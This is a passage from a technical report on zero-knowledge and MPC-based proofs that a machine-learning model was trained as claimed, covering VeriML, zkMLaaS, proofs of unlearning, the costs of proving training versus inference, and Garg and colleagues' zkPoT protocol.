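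VeriML avoids most of these by letting extra digits accumulate within an iteration, which is possible because its field can hold numbers of about 254 bits. The prediction stays at 10,000, and the circuit multiplies y by 100 to match it, so the error is −20,000. Multiplying by the input gives −4,000,000, and then by the rate, −40,000,000. At this scale, the old weight is 50,000,000 and the new one is 90,000,000. The server then divides once, by a million, and starts the next iteration from 90. If it never divided, the numbers would outgrow the field within a few iterations.

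For a batch of b examples, the full update is

w ← w − (α/b) Σ (xᵢ·w − yᵢ)xᵢ,

where α is the learning rate and xᵢ·w is the prediction for example i. Zhao and colleagues fix α and b in advance, so the circuit can treat them as constants. With a batch of 32, for instance, dividing by b means multiplying by 2⁻⁵. A learning rate that changes during training costs one extra multiplication per weight, and each additional example in the batch costs two per weight.

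### Identifiers and links

During training, the server computes a short identifier for the weights after each iteration. When training ends, it sends all the identifiers to the client, who picks iterations at random. Suppose the client picks iteration 4,217. The server saved a copy of the weights only every 50 iterations, so it loads the copy from iteration 4,200, reruns 16 updates without any cryptography, and makes a proof for the 17th. The client and server shuffle the data with the same random seed, so the client knows which batch belongs to iteration 4,217. The proof shows that the server has weights that match identifier 4,216, and that the correct update on that batch turns them into weights that match identifier 4,217.

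The two sides of the link do not match exactly, because the server computes each identifier before the final division but starts the next iteration from the weights after it. The circuit therefore allows a difference no larger than rounding could cause. Without this check, the server could start every sampled iteration from weights of zero, which would make all the predictions zero and let the server skip computing them.

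Hashing all the weights inside a circuit takes a lot of computation, so Zhao and colleagues hash only a weighted sum of them, together with a random number that keeps the hash from revealing information. The client chooses the coefficients at random. A plain sum would not distinguish the weights (3, 5) from (4, 4), since both add up to 8, but with coefficients 2 and 7 the sums are 41 and 36.

This shortcut looks unsafe. With the same coefficients, the weights (10, 3) also give 41, and anyone who knows the coefficients can find such matches. In their security analysis, Zhao and colleagues accept that the server knows the coefficients before it commits, but they arrive at a negligible chance of success by assuming that it picks the false weights without using that knowledge. In linear regression, the updated weights are a linear function of the old ones, so a server could invent two neighbouring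 identifiers, wait for the client to ask about that iteration, and solve two linear equations for weights that fit both. With 13 weights there are many solutions. A limit on the size of the weights would make this harder. Hashing every weight would prevent it, but would require the computation that VeriML was designed to avoid.

### Sigmoids and support vectors

Logistic regression uses the same update, except that each prediction goes through the sigmoid. Arithmetic circuits have no exponential operation, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a polynomial. The alternative, approximating it with several straight lines, would require comparisons to select the line for each input. In their proof system, comparing two 32-bit numbers takes 34 equations, while a multiplication takes one.

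They chose −0.004x³ + 0.197x + 0.5, which keeps the largest error small between −5 and 5. The better-known Taylor polynomial, −x³/48 + 0.25x + 0.5, is accurate only near zero. At x = 4, where the sigmoid is 0.98, their polynomial gives 1.03 and the Taylor polynomial gives 0.17.

Their polynomial also fails outside its range. At x = 10 it gives about −1.5, while the sigmoid is almost exactly 1. If the correct answer is 1, the model should hardly change, but the large computed error makes the update push x even higher, where the polynomial is even less accurate. The developer therefore has to keep x within range, for instance by rescaling the data.

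In their tests, the approximation had little effect on accuracy. On a set of banknote images, accuracy fell from 73.41% with the true sigmoid to 73.24%, and on US census records it fell from 87.81% to 86.17%. On MNIST it rose from 95.49% to 95.58%, while the Taylor polynomial reached only 87.82%. Fixed-point rounding had even less effect: Zhao and colleagues saw no obvious loss of accuracy with 32-bit numbers in a linear regression of 10,000 iterations.

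For an SVM, each iteration takes two divisions, one Euclidean projection and b + 1 comparisons. The first b comparisons find which of the b examples lie inside the gap or on the wrong side of it, and only those examples change the weights. The last comparison checks whether the weight vector is longer than a set limit. If it is, the projection shrinks it to that limit. For example, if the weights are (3, 4) and the limit is 2, the vector's length is 5, so the algorithm multiplies the weights by 2/5 and gets (1.2, 1.6). Finding the length takes a square root, which a circuit can't compute directly. As with truncation, the prover supplies the answer, and the circuit checks that 5² = 3² + 4². The prover also supplies the results of the divisions for the circuit to check.

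Zhao and colleagues ran the prover on a desktop computer with 64 gigabytes of memory and the verifier on a laptop. The table gives the prover and verifier times for one iteration as the batch grows from 32 to 128 examples.

| Model | Dataset | Features | Making a proof | Checking it | Running the circuit without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 506 Boston house prices | 13 | 0.46–0.51 s | 5.9–7.5 ms | 32–36 ms |
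| Logistic regression | 600,000 US census records | 15 | 0.42–0.47 s | 6.1–7.6 ms | 33–37 ms |
| SVM | 600,000 US census records | 15 | 0.43–0.47 s | 6.1–7.5 ms | 94–115 ms |
| Neural network | 60,000 MNIST digits | 784 | 12.0–16.7 s | 0.99–1.23 s | 0.48–1.52 s |

For the first three models, neither quadrupling the batch nor the SVM's comparisons change the proving time much. Most of that time must therefore go on work that doesn't depend on the data, probably the hash in the identifiers. Proving the linear model's predictions for 64 examples, with no hash or update, took only 0.08 seconds. Committing to the weights was a similarly large part of the work in Kang and colleagues' later proofs for MobileNet.

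The neural network has two hidden layers of 128 neurons and about 118,000 weights. To keep its circuit small, Zhao and colleagues used Freivalds' check for the matrix products and replaced the sigmoid with the polynomial. For batches of 32 and 64, the client still took longer to check an iteration's proof than to run its circuit, so it saved time only by checking a sample of the iterations. The other two models are K-means, which sorts data into clusters, and decision trees. A decision tree has no iterations, so the client samples nodes of the tree and checks that each split was the best available.

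For a linear regression of 100,000 iterations, Zhao and colleagues put the server's extra work at 2.2% of the work of training. Their figures for each iteration suggest even less. With 13 sampled iterations, the server spends about 12 seconds rerunning updates and 7 seconds making proofs, compared with 3,600 seconds of training. But the 3,600 seconds are the time for running the circuit in the software that they used to build it. One update of this model takes about 3,300 multiplications, which an ordinary program can do in microseconds. Such a program could finish the whole run in around a second, less time than the server needs for the 13 proofs, so a client with a model this small has no reason to rent a server.

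### How many iterations to check

Suppose the server skips 10% of the iterations. Each random check has a 90% chance of landing on an honest one, so the probability that 44 checks all miss the fraud is 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%. The length of the run hardly matters. More exactly, if a fraction t of N iterations is honest and the client checks c different ones, the server escapes with probability

C(tN, c) / C(N, c),

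where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. This is close to tᶜ when N is much larger than c. If the server skips 30%, the example that Zhao and colleagues use, 13 checks are enough for 99% confidence. If it skips 1%, the client needs 459.

If a server alters only one iteration in a run of 10,000, those 459 checks miss it with probability 9,541/10,000, or about 95%. To catch it 99% of the time, the client would have to check 9,900 of the 10,000 iterations.

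Zhao and colleagues assume that the server is malicious but rational, and will cheat only if cheating is profitable. Under that assumption, checking a small sample of iterations can deter cheating. A server that skips 1% of the iterations saves 1% of its costs, but 13 checks expose it about 12% of the time, and it then loses the whole payment. As long as the payment is higher than the cost of training, the server does best by running every iteration.

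A server with another motive could alter a single iteration late in the run, swapping the weights for those of a model with a backdoor, and then train correctly for the remaining iterations. The assumption rules this out because it saves no money, but such fraud would worry a regulator. Kang and colleagues' scheme for spot-checking a large batch of predictions does not have this problem, because a false prediction does not affect the others, whereas in training every later iteration starts from the altered weights. A sample showing that 99% of the iterations are correct can settle a billing dispute, but it is weak evidence that the final weights came from the stated data.

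VeriML also relies on the server to act honestly after training. To sell the model, the server sends the client the encrypted weights and a hash of the key. The client then spends about five cents to post a payment on a blockchain, which goes to whoever reveals a key with that hash. Nothing proves that the encrypted file contains the trained model, because a proof of the encryption would be far larger than the proofs of training. Zhao and colleagues cite 4.2 million equations for encrypting 300 blocks of data, and even a neural network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons would fill 25,408 blocks. They argue that a server that has already done the training gains nothing by sending a fake, and suggest that a client who wants more assurance could ask for a proof of the model's accuracy on a small test set.

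The server could also keep training after the model has stopped improving, to bill for more iterations. Proving the model's accuracy after many different epochs might take too much computation, so the paper proposes a bonus for finishing early. It leaves open what to do about a client who falsely claims that a proof failed. The blockchain contract is too simple to check the proof, so it can't be used to determine which side is lying.

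Finally, the client generates the proof system's keys, and anyone who knows the secret numbers used to make them can forge proofs. The client has no reason to deceive itself, but a regulator couldn't rely on the proofs without trusting both the client and the server.

### zkMLaaS and private training data

*zkMLaaS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar design. As Peng and colleagues describe it, the server first commits to all intermediate weights, and the client then picks some at random for the server to prove. The client or a trusted third party makes the keys, so the server can prove only the circuit that the client specified. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the client samples epochs as well as iterations, and the fixed-point numbers and approximated functions reduce accuracy by 1% to 4%.

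Xing and colleagues report that zkMLaaS needs about 273 times less proving time than a plain zkSNARK of the training run, but warn that proving only a sample of iterations weakens security. If the saving comes mainly from skipping iterations, the server proves only about one in 273, and a single altered iteration goes undetected more than 99% of the time. A survey by Peng and colleagues lists 2.2 seconds of proving and 5 milliseconds of checking for logistic regression, on a machine with eight graphics processors. These times resemble VeriML's for one iteration and can't be taken as times for the whole run. The survey also gives a proof size of 24.1 megabytes, which is hard to reconcile with a 5-millisecond check. That figure may include keys or commitments, since a VeriML proof is only 288 bytes.

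In both systems the client hands its training data to the server. Zero-knowledge proofs can't prevent this, because they hide the witness from the verifier, and the prover has to know it. A client who wants to keep medical records from the cloud company needs the company to train on data it can't read. *Achieving Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Support Vector Machine Training in the Cloud* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for SVMs with a scheme meant to protect the data and the model in the cloud and to let the cloud's customers verify the training. In VeriML, by contrast, the server sees everything and the client has to wait for the model.

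### Proving that a record is gone

Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, needed proofs of training to verify unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR let people demand that a company delete their data. A company that has trained a model on the data can try to unlearn them too, but it may prefer to pretend to have done this, because unlearning takes computing time and can make the model worse.

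Nobody can tell from the weights alone whether a company has retrained its model without a particular record, because training with and without the record can give the same weights. In the worked example above, the weight ended at 0.9. If the next record has x = 2 and y = 1.8, the model already predicts 1.8, so the error is zero and the weight stays at 0.9. If a user then asks the company to delete this record, the weight will be 0.9 whether or not the company retrains the model.

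Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore ask for proofs of what the company did. Whenever the company adds data, it proves that it trained the model on a committed dataset with an agreed function. When a user asks for a deletion, the company proves that it ran an agreed unlearning function and that the record is not in the new dataset. A chain of hashes connects successive versions of the dataset, so the company can't quietly put the record back.

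The proof of training has to cover the whole training function, because checking only a sample of updates would fail here. If each of 10,000 records causes one update per epoch, a company that secretly keeps one record changes one update in 10,000, and a random check of 459 updates would miss it 95% of the time. Eisenhofer and colleagues used Spartan, a proof system that needs no secret numbers to make its keys. This suits a service with many users, because no user would want to trust the company or another user to make the keys.

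The guarantee from a proof of unlearning depends on the unlearning technique. The most thorough technique is to retrain without the record. Amnesiac unlearning takes less computation and subtracts the updates that the record caused. In the example, the first record moved the weight from 0.5 to 0.9, an update of 0.4. Suppose a second record, with x = 1 and y = 2, then moves it to 1.01. Subtracting 0.4 leaves 0.61, but if the company had trained on the second record alone, starting from 0.5, the weight would have ended at 0.65. The second update was smaller because the first record had already moved the weight, and the subtraction doesn't correct for that. So even when a valid proof shows that the company subtracted the right updates, some influence of the deleted record remains. A third technique, which is also approximate, trains the model in reverse on the deleted record to increase its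 error there.

A company could also get around the proof that a record is gone by deleting the record and adding the same data again under an invented user's name. This is possible because each record carries a unique identifier, so that two users with the same data can make separate requests. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem aside, because an honest user might have the same data.

They tested the design on small yes-or-no classification tasks, using linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks. Proving the unlearning added little work to proving the training, though the amount depended on the technique. Retraining is the hardest technique to scale up, because the company has to prove a new training run each time it deletes data.

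## Why training is harder to prove than inference

Peng and colleagues surveyed 30 systems published between June 2017 and August 2025 and sorted them by what they prove. Seventeen prove inference, six prove a model's accuracy and seven prove training. A proof of accuracy repeats inference over a test set, so 23 of the 30 systems deal mainly with models with fixed weights.

The labels are rough. ZEN, zkCNN and zkDT are labeled as accuracy systems, although they also prove single predictions. Drynx, a 2020 system for data held by several institutions, is labeled as an inference system but also trains logistic regression. The list leaves out Eisenhofer and colleagues' proofs of unlearning. The count gives a fair idea of where researchers put their effort, but not of how much progress they made, because a proof for a model with 15 weights counts as much as one for a language model.

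Model size is a better measure. SafetyNets proved inference for a speech network with about 12 million weights in 2017. The survey's first proof of training for a network of roughly that size is zkDL, from 2023. By 2024, the largest models in the survey had 13 billion parameters for proofs of inference and about 10 million for proofs of training. Even this comparison understates the gap, because the published proving times for the 10-million-parameter networks cover single updates, and a training run has thousands.

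### Thousands of updates

In a forward pass, a layer multiplies its inputs x by its weights W to get y = Wx. Training then works backwards through the network to compute how each weight affected the error. If g is the gradient of the error with respect to y, this requires two more products at each layer. Wᵀg gives the gradient for the layer below, and gxᵀ gives the gradient for the weights. Each takes as many multiplications as Wx, so a backward pass takes about twice as many as a forward pass, and training on one example takes about three times as many as inference.

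A run of 10,000 updates with 16 examples each therefore requires as much computation as 10,000 × 16 × 3 = 480,000 forward passes. zkCNN took 88.3 seconds to prove a forward pass of VGG16, and at that rate proving the run would take 491 days.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports that Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove one update of VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG16, on a batch of 16. An update takes as much computation as 48 forward passes, so Kaizen took 27.5 seconds for the equivalent of each pass. The networks and machines differ, so this doesn't show that Kaizen is faster than zkCNN, but it does suggest that by 2024 a forward pass's worth of training no longer took much longer to prove than an inference. The number of passes was still the problem, because 10,000 updates at 22 minutes each would take 153 days to prove.

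Language models need far longer training runs. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a model with 1.6 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 400 billion tokens over 80,957 updates. This took 27.8 days on 48 H100 graphics processors. Garg and colleagues say that making a zkSNARK takes at least a thousand times as long as the training. If that ratio held here, a proof would take at least 76 years.

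Although the updates have to happen in sequence, they can be proved in parallel, because once training has finished the prover knows the weights before and after each one. A thousand machines could prove a thousand updates at once, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model with current techniques. Instead, they prove how well the finished model performs on text that an auditor picks after the developer has committed to the weights. They call this a proof of training, but in this report's terms it is a proof of accuracy, and the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long the training took.

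### Holding the run in memory

Proving a longer run also takes more memory, since the prover in most zkSNARKs has to hold all the intermediate values at once. Inference has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a network has 10 million weights and each takes up 32 bytes as a field element. The weights fill 320 megabytes for one inference, but a single proof of 10,000 updates would involve 10,000 successive versions of them, or 3.2 terabytes, before counting gradients or the values between layers.

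A prover can avoid holding the whole run by proving each update separately and joining the proofs by recursion, as Kaizen does. But each proof must then show that its update starts from the weights the previous update produced, so the prover has to make a new commitment at every update, whereas a company that only answers queries commits to its weights once. For MobileNet, committing took about as long as proving an inference. If the same were true in training, committing would add the equivalent of one forward pass to the 48 in an update with 16 examples, which is tolerable. With one example per update, it would increase the proving work by a third.

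### Rounding millions of weights

Truncation is a burden in inference too, but the number of truncations there depends on how many values the layers produce, while in training it also depends on how many weights there are. For a layer with 2,000 inputs, 2,000 outputs and a batch of 16, the forward pass produces 16 × 2,000 = 32,000 values, each of which needs a truncation. The backward pass needs another 32,000 for the gradients it sends to the layer below, 4 million for the gradients of the weights, and 4 million more after multiplying those by the learning rate. In total, it needs about 250 times as many truncations as the forward pass. VeriML's trick of dividing only once, at the end of the update, would still leave 4 million.

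The number of comparisons grows more slowly because the gradient of ReLU is 1 where the input was positive and 0 where it was negative, and the prover already worked out the sign during the forward pass.

Rounding can also stop a model from learning. At a scale of 100, as in VeriML's worked example, a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of 0.04 give a step of 0.004, which truncates to zero. The weight doesn't change, even after a thousand such updates. If the gradient is −0.04, the step is −0.004, or −0.4 when multiplied by the scale. Because the remainder can't be negative, the circuit rounds this down to −1, so the step is two and a half times too large and the next update starts from the wrong weight.

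A finer scale helps, but gradients vary in size much more than the values in a forward pass, so they need more digits. Donaghy and colleagues had this problem when they trained their model largely with 8-bit integers, which have only 256 levels. If the largest gradient in a matrix is 1.27, the levels are 0.01 apart, and every gradient smaller than 0.005 rounds to zero. They replaced the values with sums and differences of one another, which spreads out the large ones. For example, (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4). Applying this transformation to both of the matrices being multiplied leaves their product unchanged, and it cut the error in the weight gradients from about 5% to about 1%.

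Using 8-bit arithmetic worked less well for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. In an early run, 8-bit arithmetic turned some of attention's gradients into zeros, and another parameter grew steadily to compensate. The problem became visible only after about 116 billion tokens of training. The final model computes the backward pass of attention in 16-bit floating point, although part of the forward pass still uses 8 bits.

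Extra digits add work to a proof. With a table of 256 entries, a range check on an 8-bit number takes one lookup and a check on a 32-bit number takes four. In Solberg's field, whose prime is about 2³¹, the sum of just two products of signed 16-bit integers can wrap around, so a proof of training must split such numbers or use a larger field.

### Data and the optimiser

In a proof of inference, the input is usually a single image or prompt that the verifier already has. A proof of training has to show that every batch came from the committed dataset, because otherwise the prover could commit to one dataset and train on another. The prover can show this by arranging the records as the leaves of a tree of hashes. With 262,144 records, the circuit has to compute 18 hashes to show that one record belongs to the tree. Garg and colleagues used another method on a dataset of this size, with 1,024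 features per record. Their checks on the data took 3,690 seconds, about seven times the 518 seconds for the part of the proof that depends on the model.

These checks should matter much less for large networks. Logistic regression uses each number in the dataset for about two multiplications per epoch, one in the prediction and one in the gradient, while a language model with 1.6 billion parameters does billions of multiplications for every token. A prover can also reuse the checks when training a second model on the same data, or spread the work of checking over many epochs, though Donaghy and colleagues' model was trained on no document more than once.

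VeriML used plain gradient descent, which needs only the current weights and the gradient. Most language models use Adam or a variant of it, which also keeps two running averages for every weight. With Donaghy and colleagues' settings, and leaving out some details, an update with gradient g is

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g,
v ← 0.95v + 0.05g²,
w ← w − αm/(√v + ε),

where α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every weight now needs a square root and a division at every update. Over the whole of their run, that comes to about 130 trillion of each.

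Squaring also makes the range problem worse. A gradient of 0.0001 has a square of 0.00000001. At scale 65,536, the gradient becomes about 7, but its square becomes zero. Donaghy and colleagues set ε to 0.00000001 as well, so it also becomes zero and the formula divides by zero. The prover therefore has to store v with many more digits than the weights. Donaghy and colleagues keep the weights in 16 bits and both averages in 32, so the averages take up four times as much space as the weights.

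The commitment after each update must cover the averages as well as the weights. Otherwise, a dishonest prover could make up a new m before every update and move the weights wherever it liked, while each update still followed the formula.

Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights and order the data, and the proof must show that these numbers came from an agreed seed. Language models also need random numbers in inference, when they choose the next word. Different processors can produce different random numbers from the same seed. Donaghy and colleagues use a generator that computes the i-th number directly from the seed and i, so anyone can check one number without generating the ones before it. They also fix the order of the documents in advance, so it doesn't change with the number of processors.

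### The order of additions

Developers usually train in floating point, which rounds after every addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of threads. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), results differ both because programs add in different orders and because the matrix units in different chips combine partial sums differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same networks on three types of NVIDIA processor with the same software, data order and random seed, and the weights drifted further and further apart.

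Addition in a finite field is exact and gives the same result in any order, so a proof in field arithmetic won't reproduce the graphics processor's rounded, order-dependent result. Inference has this problem too, but it is manageable there. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reproduced every bit of a language model's forward pass on an ordinary processor, given the details of the original hardware and software. The only relevant detail that changed during operation was the number of requests in the batch. A provider can also run the same rounded model that it proves, and the answers will barely change.

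Tiny numerical differences grow during training. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer image network twice. The two runs differed only in one initial weight, by the smallest amount that 32-bit floating point allows. The networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. By the end both were about 90% accurate, but they were different networks. Rounding therefore need not make a trained model worse, but a developer can't train in floating point, rerun the training in fixed point for the proof, and expect to get the same weights.

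Summers and Dinneen saw this instability only in networks with more than one layer. When they made the same change to a linear model, its weights stayed close to their original path throughout training. The instability therefore had little effect on the early proofs for linear and logistic regression.

One solution is to make floating-point training reproducible. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that fixing the order of additions reduces the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%, and that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 made their whole training system deterministic. Donaghy and colleagues went further by letting anyone rerun any update of their model on an NVIDIA processor, an Apple chip or an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits.

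This gives training the exact definition that a proof needs, but proving it would still take a lot of computation, because the circuit would have to reproduce every floating-point rounding. Integer arithmetic is easier to prove. Most of the matrix products in Donaghy and colleagues' model multiply 8-bit integers and add up the results in 32 bits. These sums are exact in any order, and a circuit could check them directly. The Adam optimizer and several other steps still use floating point.

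The alternative is to accept any result within a tolerance. *TAO* (2025), a system for checking neural networks by recomputing disputed steps, sets separate error bounds for each type of operation. But a dishonest trainer could exploit the tolerance at every update of a long run. Srivastava and colleagues consider a similar weakness in their own scheme. Their auditor repeats the training and copies the trainer's choice whenever a number falls on the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, which happened about 20 to 25 times per update. With n such choices, a trainer could pick from up to 2ⁿ models. They argue that the trainer couldn't plant a backdoor of its choosing, because all these models come from the correct data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

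### Who wanted the proofs

Memory, truncation and floating point make inference harder to prove too. Only training adds the wide range of gradients, the optimiser's averages and the link to a committed dataset. A proof of training must also cover a long run, whereas a customer can ask for a proof of a single inference answer. These obstacles explain why proofs of training take more computing resources, but researchers may also have favoured inference because more people wanted proofs of it.

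There is some evidence for this. Allen and colleagues credit blockchain developers with much of the progress in zero-knowledge proofs. Every computer in a blockchain network repeats the programs that run on it, so running a neural network there would be very wasteful, but checking a short proof of its output is practical. In their survey, Peng and colleagues describe six commercial projects, and the early uses they see are mostly inference on blockchains. Modulus Labs built a trading bot and a chess engine whose moves come with proofs. None of the six sells proofs of training. Research papers often use paid model services as an example, but the survey names no large provider that offers proofs to its customers.

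Researchers could prove training only for models that people did not pay others to train. Srivastava and colleagues make this point about logistic regression, and it applies even more to VeriML's linear model. Garg and colleagues suggest more plausible users of training proofs, such as a lender accused of unfair decisions or a company accused of copying a competitor's model. But these users would need one proof per model, perhaps only after a complaint, whereas a model service might need proofs for thousands of answers a day.

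Gensyn, the company behind Donaghy and colleagues' model, is building a network for training models on strangers' computers, so it could use proofs of training. Instead of proving its training, it released its data and every hundredth version of the weights so that volunteers could rerun individual updates. Rerunning is much faster. Srivastava and colleagues trained and audited one update of VGG-11 in 6 seconds, compared with 22 minutes for Kaizen. But whoever reruns an update has to see the data and the weights, so this doesn't work for a hospital with private data or a company with a secret model.

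None of this measures demand directly, and demand depends on how much computation a proof needs, since few people would order one that takes years. The computation needed could by itself explain why proofs of training stayed small. Low demand is a more likely reason so few people worked on them, but that is an inference from who built what.

Governments might have the strongest interest in proofs of training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, asks how they could check that companies and other countries follow agreed rules when training large models. In March 2023, before zkDL and Kaizen, Shavit dismissed cryptographic methods because they "cannot yet be scaled to cutting-edge model training". Shavit thought companies would accept an extra cost of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. A proof that takes a thousand times as long as the training would add about 100,000%.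 Shavit proposed instead that chips record occasional snapshots of the weights, and that inspectors rerun parts of the training on computers that both sides trust.

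## A full proof of training for logistic regression, 2023

VeriML proved only a sample of its training run, and Ligero++ checked only the fit of the final weights. In 2023, Garg and colleagues published a protocol that proves every update of a logistic regression while hiding the data and the weights. They also formally defined such proofs and named them zero-knowledge proofs of training (zkPoT).

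### What a zkPoT has to show

The definition starts from a public learning algorithm C, which turns training data and random numbers into a model, so that model = C(data, rand). A zkPoT for C consists of three procedures:

- Commit(data, rand) gives a digest σ of the data and the random numbers.
- Prove(data, rand) gives the model, a digest σ′ of the model, and a proof π.
- Verify(σ, σ′, π) accepts or rejects.

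The verifier sees the two digests, the proof and the specification of C, which includes the number of steps, the learning rate and the batch size. The data, the random numbers and all the weights stay hidden. An honest prover always convinces the verifier. Once σ is fixed, a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting the verifier to accept any model other than C(data, rand). Zero knowledge requires that a program that has seen neither the data nor the model could produce digests and a proof that nobody can feasibly distinguish from real ones, which means the real ones reveal nothing about the data or the model.

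Tan, Gascón and colleagues object in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that a prover who draws the random numbers can pick a favourable seed. Garg and colleagues allow the verifier to supply the random numbers instead.

The definition also requires the proof to be shorter than the computation, and it lets the prover's work grow only slightly faster than the computation does. The verifier's work may grow in proportion to the training, which a zkSNARK would not allow. In *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, a talk about the protocol, Garg, Goel and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a company proves the training only once per model. A longer proof and a slower check are then acceptable in exchange for a faster prover.

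### Computing on shares

The protocol builds on secure multiparty computation (MPC), in which several parties compute a function of secret data that none of them can see. Each party holds a share of every secret number. To share the number 5, for example, a dealer picks a random line that has the value 5 at X = 0, such as 5 + 3X, and gives its values at 1, 2 and 3 to three parties. Their shares are 8, 11 and 14. One share reveals nothing, because a line through it could have any value at 0, but two shares determine the line. (In practice all of this happens in a finite field.)

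The parties can add two secrets without talking to each other. If they also hold shares of 2 on the line 2 + 4X, namely 6, 10 and 14, each party adds its two shares. The sums 14, 21 and 28 lie on 7 + 7X, which has the value 7 at 0. Multiplying the shares works too, but the products 48, 110 and 196 lie on the curve 10 + 26X + 12X², which takes three shares to determine instead of two. The parties therefore exchange messages after a multiplication to get back to shares on a line.

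In 2007 Ishai, Kushilevitz, Ostrovsky and Sahai showed how to build proofs from MPC, a method called MPC-in-the-head. The prover simulates all the parties on its own computer and commits to each party's view with a hash. A view consists of the shares the party started with and the messages it sent and received. The verifier picks some parties at random, and the prover opens their views. The verifier redoes those parties' calculations and checks that their messages match. The opened shares are too few to reveal the data.

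A prover who wants a false result has to make more than one of the imaginary parties cheat, because a lone cheat's shares would no longer lie on the same curve as everyone else's, and honest parties would notice. Garg and colleagues use 512 parties and set the degrees of the curves so that about half of the parties must cheat to change the result. The verifier opens 64 of them, so the chance of missing every cheat is about 2⁻⁶⁴. That is small enough when a verifier picks the parties live. With the Fiat–Shamir transformation, though, the prover can keep trying new hashes until one gives a choice that misses every cheat, and 2⁶⁴ attempts would take a lot of computation but are conceivable.

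### Truncation with a mask

MPC-in-the-head suits training because it makes truncation easy. Take the product 29,568 from the first section, which the prover has to divide by 256. The parties hold shares of it and of two random masks. The low mask lies between 0 and 255, say 40, and the high mask, say 1,000, gets multiplied by 256. The parties add everything up and publish the total:

29,568 + 40 + 256,000 = 285,608.

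Anyone can now divide this public number by 256 and find the remainder, 168. Each party subtracts 168 from its share of 29,568 + 40 and divides the result by 256 in the field. This works because 29,568 + 40 − 168 = 29,440, which is an exact multiple of 256. Each party now has a share of 115, and the circuit never has to split the secret number into bits.

With a low mask of 200 instead of 40, the remainder would be 72 and the result 116. The exact answer is 115.5, and over all possible masks the protocol gives 115 half the time and 116 the other half. This should help with the rounding problem from the previous section, in which small steps always truncate to zero. Here, a step of 0.4 becomes 1 40% of the time and 0 otherwise, so it is right on average. But the prover draws the masks, so a dishonest prover could choose which way each number rounds.

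The range checks now apply to the masks. With a "low" mask of 256,040, the same calculation would give 1,115 instead of 115. To show that every mask is in its range, the prover has to commit to the mask's binary digits and prove that each digit is 0 or 1. The advantage is that it can do this before it has any data.

### Joining two kinds of proof

MPC-in-the-head needs little cryptography besides hashing, so the prover is fast. But the verifier must receive everything the opened parties saw and redo their work. In the usual version, the proof is also at least as long as the computation. A zkSNARK avoids both problems, but the prover must do heavy cryptographic work on every intermediate value, including those in the range checks.

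Garg and colleagues combine MPC-in-the-head with techniques from zkSNARKs, using each for the part it does well. MPC-in-the-head handles the truncations and comparisons, and the verifier sees the opened parties' messages. The zkSNARK techniques handle the long sums of products and the parties' shares of the training data, which would otherwise make up most of the proof.

To keep the number of messages down, the scheme packs 64 numbers into each share, using a curve of higher degree that passes through all 64. The parties can then multiply 64 pairs of numbers by doing one multiplication each, so all 512 parties together do only about eight times as many multiplications as the training itself.

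Even with packing, the proof would be too long, because each party's share of the data is a 64th of the size of the dataset, and opening 64 parties would mean sending as many numbers as the dataset contains. The prover instead commits to each party's data shares with a polynomial commitment. It must then prove that the opened parties' sums of products agree with the messages they sent. The verifier supplies random coefficients that combine these equations into a single equation, which the prover proves with a version of sumcheck. If any of the original equations is false, the combined one is almost certainly false too.

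In ordinary MPC, a trusted outsider could deal out the shares and masks at the start. Here the prover deals them out and adds short proofs that the shares lie on proper curves and that the masks are in range.

### One batch, step by step

The largest test used batches of 1,024 records with 1,024 features each. Every update goes through five steps:

1. **Predictions.** For each group of 64 records, a party multiplies its share of each feature by its share of the matching weight. It adds up the 1,024 products and a random mask, and sends the total to one party that acts as leader. The leader reassembles the masked totals and deals new shares on curves of the original degree. The parties subtract the mask and truncate.
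2. **Activation.** The parties apply a substitute for the sigmoid, which is 0 below −1/2, x + 1/2 between −1/2 and 1/2, and 1 above that. This takes two comparisons per record.
3. **Errors.** The parties subtract the true answers. Each share now holds the errors of 64 different records, but the next step needs shares that hold one record's error 64 times over. The parties publish the errors with masks added, make new shares in the right arrangement, and take the masks off again.
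4. **Update.** For each group of 64 features, a party multiplies the data by the errors, adds up the products for all 1,024 records, and again sends a single masked number. After another truncation, the parties multiply the gradient by the learning rate, divide by the batch size and subtract the result from the weights.
5. **Weights.** The parties rearrange their shares of the new weights in the same way as the errors, ready for the next batch.

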